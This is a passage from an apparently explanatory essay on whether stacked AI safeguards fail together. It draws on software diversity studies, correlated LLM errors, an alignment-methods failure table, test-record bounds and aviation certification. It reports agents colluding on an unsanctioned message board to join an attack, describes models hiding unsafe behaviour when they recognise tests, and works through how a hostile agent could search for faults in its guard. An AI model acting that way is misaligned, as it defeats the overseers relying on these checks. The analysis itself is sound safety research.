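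Again, most of the programs were excellent, and more than half (27) never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Using different tools did not reliably produce different failures. Among the programs that failed at least once, 158 pairs came from different tools, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

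Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are nearly in a line, for example, the circle through them can be enormous, but a much smaller one will cover them. Another shared mistake came from ambiguous wording in the specification. Better wording might have prevented that mistake, but probably not the one about circles.

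Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages make the benefit look more general than it was. One very bad program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average, but in a group of three, two ordinary programs easily outvote it. Groups that failed had about 416 failures on average, and none had more than 419. Voting worked very well against unusual mistakes made by one program, but it hardly helped when two of the three programs had the common mistake.

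None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. A developer who used only Codex would have done better than one who mixed tools for variety, although nobody could have known this before running the tests.

### Mistakes that language models share

Programs are an unusually clear case because anyone can compare their answers with a correct one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes in more than 350 language models' answers to ordinary test questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them.

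Goel and colleagues also studied this in 2025, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. According to Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), they found that models' errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and they argue that this undermines using models to oversee other models.

These studies examined test answers, so they don't give a failure rate for any particular stack of safeguards. Two monitors could also miss the same attack for different reasons, and the harm would be the same. But the trend gives reason to doubt that better models will be better checks on each other. A stronger monitor may make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes the monitored system also makes.

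Ghanem gives an example from software security, where one model may write a program, another review it and a third test it. An analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models found that at least 62% had security flaws, and that the models made broadly the same kinds of error. If the reviewer was trained on similar code, it may treat the same flaws as normal. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet measured whether all three roles fail together.

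The type of check seems to matter more than the number of checks. Yang (2026) found in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that AI judges of agents' actions tend to miss the same cases, while a set of fixed rules and one AI judge fail almost independently on pooled data.

The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what happens when many similar agents could restrain each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack.

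If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of raising an effective alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been less than one in 100,000, yet the breach went ahead. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and monitoring each other does not appear to have been their job, so this was not a fair test of AI oversight. About 500 did not join, and some of those might have made useful monitors if asked. The messages are a more serious problem for relying on large numbers, because once agents can influence each other, their choices are no longer independent, even if they began that way.

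### Seven alignment methods and seven ways to fail

The evidence so far is mostly about programs and barriers. Dung and Mai ask the same question about alignment methods. Besides reinforcement learning from human feedback and Scientist AI, they consider five methods:

- *AI feedback*, in which a model rates another model's answers against written principles
- *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
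- *debate*, in which two models argue and a person picks the winner
- *representation engineering*, which finds and alters the patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty
- *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs and a new model learns from the combined result.

Dung and Mai compare these methods with seven failure modes. A method may cost so much that developers won't use it. AI may become extremely capable, or improve in a sudden jump. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Several AIs may collude. A model may show "emergent misalignment", in which training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other ways. Judging a piece of work may be no easier than doing it. Finally, a model may generalise dangerously from its training, behaving well only in situations like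 those it trained on. The table shows which methods they consider vulnerable to each.

| Method | High cost | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
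| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three cheapest methods to add to today's training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share five weaknesses, which Dung and Mai trace to the training process they have in common. Dangerous generalisation threatens every method except Scientist AI. If it had a 5% chance of arising and would defeat all of the other six, a developer who combined those six would still have at least a 5% chance of failure.

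The most promising practical combination in the table is debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering would miss, and representation engineering covers most of debate's weaknesses. Both are still vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai also say that they know of no leading general-purpose model with debate built in, and that researchers would have to find out whether the two methods work together.

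Dung and Mai filled in the table using arguments and earlier research, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some entries are easy to defend. For example, human feedback is safe from collusion between AIs because it involves no second AI. Other entries are much less certain. Dung and Mai mark debate as safe from deception partly because of proofs that honest arguments win, but those proofs hold only under idealised conditions. In a few places, the text contradicts the table. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it as safe from both in the table.

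Even an accurate table of this kind would not show how strongly the failures are correlated. "Yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so it could mean a 2% chance or a 90% chance. Two methods with the same weakness may also fail on different occasions, as the programs with the cosine mistake usually did. The table is most useful as a list of shared causes to investigate, and it gives a good reason not to count three similar training methods as three separate protections.

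### When an extra safeguard causes harm

Except in a majority vote, the extra layers discussed so far have at worst added nothing. But in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper about guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that more protection can make people less safe in three ways.

Each added safeguard can introduce a danger of its own. If each guard independently has a 1% chance of being a malicious insider, a site with five guards has about a 5% chance of employing at least one, and a site with twenty has about an 18% chance. This matters if one insider can do great harm alone. An AI monitor poses a similar danger if it has access to secrets or can change what other systems do.

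People may also work less carefully when they expect someone else to catch the problem. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of faults. After a second reviewer joins, each relaxes and misses 35%. Even if they miss faults independently, together they miss about 12%, more than the first reviewer missed alone. OpenAI's plan to let any of several senior leaders veto a training run could have this problem if each leader assumes the others have read the documents closely.

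Sagan's third concern is that people who feel safer take bigger risks. If a new safeguard halves the chance that each use of a system causes harm, and the developer responds by using the system twice as much, the expected number of harmful events stays the same.

None of these effects is inevitable. A simple filter that can only block output is unlikely to become a threat itself, and a manager can test reviewers with planted faults to check that they are still paying attention. Sagan's argument is strongest against the assumption that an extra layer can only help. The formula *pⁿ* leaves out these effects because it holds *p* fixed as *n* grows, though adding layers may change how well people use each one.

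### What would show that safeguards are independent

To find out whether safeguards fail together, testers have to run them on the same cases and count the joint misses. Testing each safeguard separately is not enough, because two monitors that each miss 5% of attacks may miss exactly the same attacks or entirely different ones.

Ghanem proposes a way to compare a system that creates flaws with one that looks for them. Divide the rate at which flaws actually get through by the rate that independence predicts:

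ratio = P(flaw gets through) / [P(flaw occurs) × P(checker misses an unrelated flaw)].

Suppose an AI puts a flaw in 20% of its programs, and a reviewer misses 10% of flaws that testers took from other sources. If the AI's and the reviewer's failures are independent, 2% of programs will contain a flaw that gets past the reviewer. If the real figure is 8%, the ratio of real to predicted is 4, because the reviewer misses the AI's flaws four times as often as other flaws. A ratio of 1 fits independence, and a ratio below 1 would mean the reviewer is better at spotting this AI's flaws than other flaws.

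One overall ratio can be misleading, so Ghanem recommends a separate figure for each kind of flaw. A checker may be independent of the builder on memory errors but share all its blind spots about access permissions. Testers should also measure again whenever either model changes. Buying from two companies is weak evidence of independence, since both may have trained on the same data or even licensed the same model. Ghanem predicts that measured overlap in data and training will be a better guide to independence than the company's name, and says what result would prove this wrong.

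Human reviewers can also lose their independence from the machine they check. Ghanem expects a reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first to repeat more of its mistakes than one who writes down an opinion beforehand. A developer who counts human review as a separate layer should therefore check whether reviewers record their opinions before seeing the verdict.

Tests are better at disproving independence than at confirming it. Suppose two safeguards each miss one attack in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss the same attack about once in 10,000 attacks. If they always fail together, 1,000 test attacks should produce about ten joint misses, enough to reveal the dependence. But seeing no joint misses wouldn't confirm independence, because even if the true rate were ten times what independence predicts, the testers would have a 37% chance of seeing none. Butler and Finelli, in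 *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates required of life-critical software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that separately written programs can't be assumed to fail independently, and that their actual dependence is hard to measure.

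The remaining evidence has to come from how the safeguards work. Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers look for causes that could disable several parts at once and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make designs different. An AI developer could do the same by listing everything that two safeguards share, including training data, base model, computers, passwords and the staff who maintain them. The developer could then break each shared item in a test and see which safeguards still work. This would give good evidence about the causes on the list, but none about any the developer left out.

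If a developer can show nothing about whether the safeguards fail independently, Eslamimehr's weaker bound still applies. The chance that every safeguard fails is never higher than the failure rate of the most reliable one.

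## How low the failure rate must be, and whether it can be shown

Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how often people use the system and whether they can undo a failure. If each use fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *N* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. On average it gives one harmful answer a day. The chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63% on a given day, which is lower than the near-certainty their approximation implies, and 99.9% over a week.

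To keep the chance of any failure below a small limit *δ*, *p* must be no more than about *δ*/*N*. *N* should count only the queries that give the model a chance to cause a disaster. If a model answers a billion queries a day and all of them count, a limit of 1% a year requires a failure rate below about 3 in 100 trillion. Few queries are that dangerous, however, and if only one in a million is, the required rate is about 3 in 100 million. A developer can therefore make the target easier to reach by giving the model fewer chances to cause a disaster.

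Civil aviation has a target of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that, at that rate, one critical system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. This figure is consistent with each aircraft flying about nine hours a day. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats the aviation number only as an analogy for AI, because alignment research has no long accident record or settled list of failure modes, and the systems keep changing.

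### Errors people can correct and errors they cannot

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. Only its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it matters. This requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

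In this setting, retraining corrects errors. When conditions change, the system may make new mistakes, but each costs little and becomes training data. Let *ρ* be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the system to do worse than an aligned one by at most a constant times

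*ρk*√*T*.

Suppose a bad decision costs at most £10, retraining takes 100 decisions to catch up, and the constant is 1. Over a million decisions, the total loss is at most £1 million, or an average of £1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most £10 million, or an average of 10p per decision. If a single decision could destroy a city, *ρ* would be so large that the bound would be useless.

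This bound provably holds only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks if developers can find a good way to score decisions. People can correct a mistake only if they recognise it, and he warns that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

When errors can be corrected, redundancy with correction may be enough. Suppose an AI agent approves refunds for a shop. An automatic check misses 1% of wrong refunds, a human reviewer misses 5%, and a weekly audit misses 2%. If these fail independently, all three miss one wrong refund in 100,000. The shop can recover much of the money from the wrong refunds the audit finds, and it also learns how often the other two checks fail.

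Now suppose the agent approves orders for synthetic DNA, and one wrong approval could start a pandemic. The audit may come too late to prevent harm, so the company can count only on the other two safeguards, which together miss one dangerous order in 2,000. It also can't safely learn their failure rates by waiting for failures. Holding every order until the audit is finished would make the audit a safeguard again. Delays and backups can often lower the stakes of a decision in this way, but they don't help if the system can tamper with them.

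### What a clean test record shows

In a high-stakes setting, developers need to know the failure rate before anything fails. Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about

3/*n*.

After a million tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is three in a million, so the system could still fail 3,000 times in a billion uses. To bring the bound down to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion tests with no failures, or about 4.7 billion with one.

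Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should expect. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure, which is more than 100,000 years. Anyone who wants an even chance of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe, before testing starts, that the program will survive a million.

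*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, calculates how long such tests would take for flight software with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be about 114 years. The paper makes an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. If an input arrives once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected wait is 16 days.

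Some AI tests are closer to this exception. Running in parallel, 10,000 copies of a chatbot could complete three billion ten-second conversations in about 35 days, while the same number of copies of an agent would need more than 340 years to complete three billion ten-hour tasks. Very large tests are therefore far more practical for short answers than for agents that work alone for long periods.

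Somebody also has to decide whether the system passed each test. In 2011, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini's retrospective on their earlier paper, noted that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The limit is then how far testers can trust the test equipment and the method of judging results. An automated judge that overlooks one kind of harm will report no failures of that kind, however many tests it marks.

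Developers gain less and less from fixing the failures they find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trends from six experimental programs down to the aviation target. On those trends, finding just the last fault that testers had to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

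AI developers who retrain a model after each failure probably face the same pattern, since testers tend to find the common failures first. Retraining may also introduce new failures. Developers can rule these out only with more testing, because the earlier failure-free record applies to the previous version of the model.

### How aviation approves software it cannot test enough

Regulators approve flight software without proof that its failure rate is low enough. *Design for validation* reports that the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Regulators relied largely on evidence that developers had followed the good practices set out in DO-178B. Littlewood and Strigini thought this did not inspire confidence, because the standard required a very low failure rate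 but accepted evidence that could not establish it. Others drew the opposite conclusion from their work and argued that regulators were right not to demand a demonstration that nobody could give.

Good practice can still be evidence that a program has no dangerous faults, which Littlewood and Strigini call evidence of perfection. This differs from evidence of a low failure rate. If a program has a 99% chance of being free of dangerous faults, its chance of ever failing dangerously is at most 1%, however many times people use it. But a program known to fail once in a billion uses has a 1% chance of failing within ten million uses, and will almost certainly fail within ten billion.

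If a development method succeeded on all *n* similar earlier projects, and we had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, which is not enough for a life-critical system. Small changes to a proven design give better grounds for trust, because most of the old evidence still applies. AI developers have less of this evidence when a new model is much more capable than the last.

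Some products are very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in 1990. People learned this by running many copies for a long time. That method is reasonable for telephone switches, but it is a bad way to find out whether an AI system will cause an irreversible disaster.

*Design for validation* proposes building systems whose reliability doesn't directly depend on quantities nobody can measure accurately. For AI, this would mean working out what evidence can be obtained before choosing the design. Testers can already find harmful answers from current language models, so there is little evidence that these models are perfect. It is more useful to ask how often those answers occur.

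### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

Testers can estimate some rare events without waiting for them to happen. Angell and colleagues showed why this is necessary. They gave five language models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

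Their method is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those 50. The estimated rate is

(50/500) × (1/1,000) = 1/10,000.

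A tester who drew 500 answers from the original model would have about a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

Across tests of harmful requests, flattery and invented facts, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also showed that harmless rewording could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the rate for another. Still, Angell and colleagues could combine estimates from many requests to predict average and worst-case harm on requests they had not used.

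This is progress, but the models in these experiments were small, and the method needs access to a model's internals. The researchers also checked their estimates of harmful answers against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to show much about rates far below one in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where ordinary sampling is impractical. It finds that one family of methods tends to overestimate how often rare events occur, because these methods treat features of a model's internal activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

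Another approach needs only the model's answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts by a fixed random procedure, keep those that produce the worst responses, search nearby for prompts that produce worse responses, and repeat. They then multiply together the proportion kept in each round and the proportion of final samples that show the target behaviour. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and a fifth of the final samples show the behaviour, its estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

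Eshra and colleagues targeted extremely long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are not the harms that matter most here. Their estimates also depend on the artificial prompts, and they say these estimates should not be read as rates in actual use. The search also works by following increasingly bad behaviour, so it has nothing to follow in a model that behaves perfectly until it sees a particular trigger.

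OpenAI simulates conversations like those in real use, but Eshra and colleagues note that this loses precision when the behaviour is rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to forecast rare behaviours by measuring how likely individual prompts are to produce them, then extrapolating from the highest values to many more prompts. This assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data, which is what a developer most needs to establish.

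### When the system recognises the test

All these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Navaie warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, so passing a test could be a sign of deception.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of its tests and always behaves well in them, but otherwise behaves as it would in use. Only the unrecognised tests provide information, so the upper bound after *n* clean tests rises from 3/*n* to

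3/[*n*(1 − *r*)].

If the model recognises 99% of its tests, a million clean tests count as only 10,000, and the bound allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound. The developer usually doesn't know *r*. Importance sampling doesn't solve this, because it estimates how the original model would answer the test prompt, including any good behaviour that the model shows only in tests.

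Even an honest model may meet conditions in use that nobody tested. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can cover a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. The 3/*n* bound therefore holds only if the tests are a fair sample of future use.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, but people can make mistakes in proofs too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this point while examining claims that particle colliders could not destroy the Earth. An argument that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only the chance *if the argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

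P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a company has a proof that its DNA synthesiser has at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of causing a pandemic over its lifetime. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that one of the proof's assumptions is mistaken. If so, the chance of a pandemic is also one in a thousand. With these numbers, which Ord and colleagues use in a general example, the total is

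10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about a thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Even a proof that reduced the claimed risk to zero would leave the total at one in a million. If the mistaken assumption instead made a pandemic 10% likely, the total would be about one in 10,000.

Error rates in medicine help in judging whether one in a thousand is too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions are an imperfect guide, since some result from misconduct and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Neither figure measures the error rate of a formal proof, but both make a one-in-a-billion chance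 of error hard to believe.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A computer that checks every step of a proof can make calculation errors very unlikely, but it doesn't make the theory or the model more likely to be right. Suppose the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance given that theory, and the calculations have a 99% chance of being correct. The argument then has about a 2.1% chance of being flawed, which perfect calculations would reduce only to about 1.1%. Similarly, most of the errors that remained in verified software came from assumptions about hardware, operating systems and networks.

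Uncertainty about a moderate risk could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than claimed. But when the claimed risk is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher.

No argument is completely free of doubt, but a second, independent argument can reduce it. If two such arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when both are flawed, the doubt adds only 10⁻⁹ to the total risk. Like redundant safeguards, though, redundant arguments can fail together, as two proofs do when they rely on the same mistaken model of the world.

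The formula applies equally to a test record, which may be unrepresentative, and to redundant safeguards, which may share a cause of failure. Littlewood and Strigini add that even if we knew a proof was wrong, we wouldn't know whether the system was dangerous, since its failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such data, developers can only guess roughly how much to trust a proof.

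### Checking assumptions one at a time

When both kinds of evidence are uncertain, a million representative tests may be stronger evidence than a proof based on a doubtful model. But people can check a proof's listed assumptions one by one, whereas a test record does not show which changes in conditions would make it invalid.

Testing can find mistakes that nobody thought to list, as it did with CompCert, a verified compiler. A developer with a proof therefore still has good reason to test, especially in ways that don't rely on the proof's assumptions.

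Risk modellers try to combine different kinds of evidence. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke nuclear disasters down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each, and combined the estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this approach assumes people can identify most failure modes in advance, which is much harder for general-purpose AI. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no agreement on what that is.

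Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals, one that estimates the risk of particular scenarios and one that uses Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others. Suppose a cyberattack has three steps, and an average attacker has a 10% chance of completing the first and a 20% chance at each of the others. Multiplying these gives a 0.4% chance of completing all three. But an attacker who completes the first step is probably more skilled than average. If that attacker has a 50% chance at each later step, the overall chance is 2.5%. A Bayesian network can include this dependence, but it still needs probabilities that experts find difficult to estimate accurately. Jackson and colleagues also list how to track a risk model's assumptions among the field's open questions.

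Developers could record those assumptions in a safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that many AI safety cases concentrate on deployment, and in effect call a system safe because its developers looked for problems and found none. Aircraft engineers base their case for safety on decisions they made throughout the design as well as on tests. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case early and keep revising it until they retire the system. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before training continues is a step in this direction.

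Such a document reduces doubt only if someone checks it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample was small and only one person assessed it, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check was still only 28%.

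## Whether one verified part makes redundancy work

Engineers who certify nuclear plants and aircraft can neither test a complex system enough nor fully trust a proof about it. Some of them argue that redundancy is most valuable when one of the redundant parts is simple enough to verify, a position between relying on layers of protection and relying on guarantees.

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, for example, has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor alone. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The target was instead for it to fail at most 0.1% of the times the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system does much less and does not depend on software. It is simple enough that engineers might reasonably claim it has no design faults.

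### Multiplying two different kinds of probability

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) calculated how much reliability such a claim supports in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. They call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. The probability that A fails on a random demand is *p*_A. B is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure, and *p*_B is the probability that it has such a fault. The calculation excludes hardware failures.

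1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never fails. So the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. An imperfect B might still work on this demand. Littlewood and Rushby ignore that possibility and assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This gives an upper bound: P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. The right-hand side equals P(A fails | B is imperfect) × *p*_B.
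4. A fault somewhere in B does not make A any more or less likely to fail on this demand, so the first factor is just *p*_A.

Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ of demands, or one in 100,000.

The same multiplication would be wrong if B were an ordinary channel that failed on 1% of demands. When A fails, the demand is probably hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, so B is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, B fails every time A does, and the system fails on one demand in 1,000. Imperfection, by contrast, doesn't depend on the demand, because B either has a fault or doesn't before any demand arrives.

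In this example, the possibly perfect channel also gives the system a 99% chance of never failing, however many demands it gets. In the remaining 1% of cases, the system may fail as often as A does.

Evidence for a small *p*_B can come from a simple design, a machine-checked proof and tests without failures. A proof alone is not enough, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible, but they admit that nobody has experience assigning them. If final testing of B reveals even one failure, engineers can no longer claim that B is perfect and have to replace it.

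### Linked doubts

Nobody knows *p*_A or *p*_B exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. For instance, if A fails in testing, assessors may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so trust B less as well. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues expect an assessor's beliefs about the two channels to be dependent.

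Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developers misunderstood the task. If they did, A fails on 1% of demands and B has a 10% chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, neither ever fails. On average, *p*_A is still 10⁻³ and *p*_B is still 10⁻². But the average of their product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, ten times the product of the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability *C* that some common fault defeats both channels. If *C* is large enough to account for all the linked doubts, the bound becomes

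*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B,

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessors' average estimates when there is no common fault. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, partly because British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no lower figure for common-cause faults. The total in the original example is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved both channels to 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. A verified part therefore doesn't escape the limit that Eslamimehr proved for any stack of safeguards with a shared cause of failure.

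Littlewood and a colleague, Andrey Povyakalo, found another approach that doesn't assume independence, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*_B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸. That leaves up to a 15% chance that the claim is wrong, which is a lot for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

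### If the system chooses the demands

Littlewood and Rushby consider only random demands, so any conclusion about demands chosen by an AI system is an inference from their derivation.

Suppose A is a capable AI agent with bad aims and B is the guard meant to stop it. A can look for a fault in B and misbehave only where it finds one. Step 4 then fails, because whether A causes harm on a given occasion depends on whether B has a fault. The first factor could be as high as 1, so the bound rises from *p*_A × *p*_B to *p*_B. In the example, it rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100.

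This is still better than a stack of imperfect layers in one respect. According to the search argument, an agent with enough attempts will eventually get past such a stack, but no number of attempts will get it past a perfect guard. The 1% therefore doesn't grow with the length of the search, as long as the agent cannot tamper with the guard or go around it.

Alignment methods also help here. If there is a 5% chance that the agent is searching for faults, and this is independent of whether the guard has any, the bound is

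0.05 × 10⁻² + 0.95 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁴,

or about one in 2,000. Nearly all of this comes from the first term. Making an honest agent ten times more reliable would barely change the total, while halving the chance that it is hostile, or that the guard has a fault, would roughly halve it.

### A perfect guard against the wrong thing

The bound applies only to failures that B can prevent. If a fifth of A's dangerous failures are of a kind that B was not built to stop, those alone happen on one in 5,000 demands, which is 20 times the bound of one in 100,000. Further proof that B works as designed would not lower that rate.

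In aircraft, the simple channel is often a monitor that raises an alarm when the main system malfunctions. Aviation guidelines allow a system to reach the highest assurance level by combining a less rigorously developed main channel with a monitor developed to that level. Littlewood and Rushby support the approach but describe two incidents in which the monitoring itself went wrong.

In February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but the computer in charge of moving it could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but another computer was designed to ignore its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed, perhaps to prevent false alarms. One was still counted as healthy, so the warnings were ignored. Littlewood and Rushby suggest instead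 monitoring how fuel is distributed between the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier.

The other incident began when American Airlines Flight 903 stalled in May 1997. A monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. Because the monitor worked as its designers specified, proving that it met its specification would not have prevented the reset.

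Flight 903 also shows that a guard needs something safe to do when it intervenes. An unnecessary reactor shutdown wastes money, but an aircraft has to keep flying. An AI agent that only drafts documents can usually stop safely, but stopping may be dangerous for an agent that is halfway through rerouting power around a damaged line.

### Little trust in the learned part

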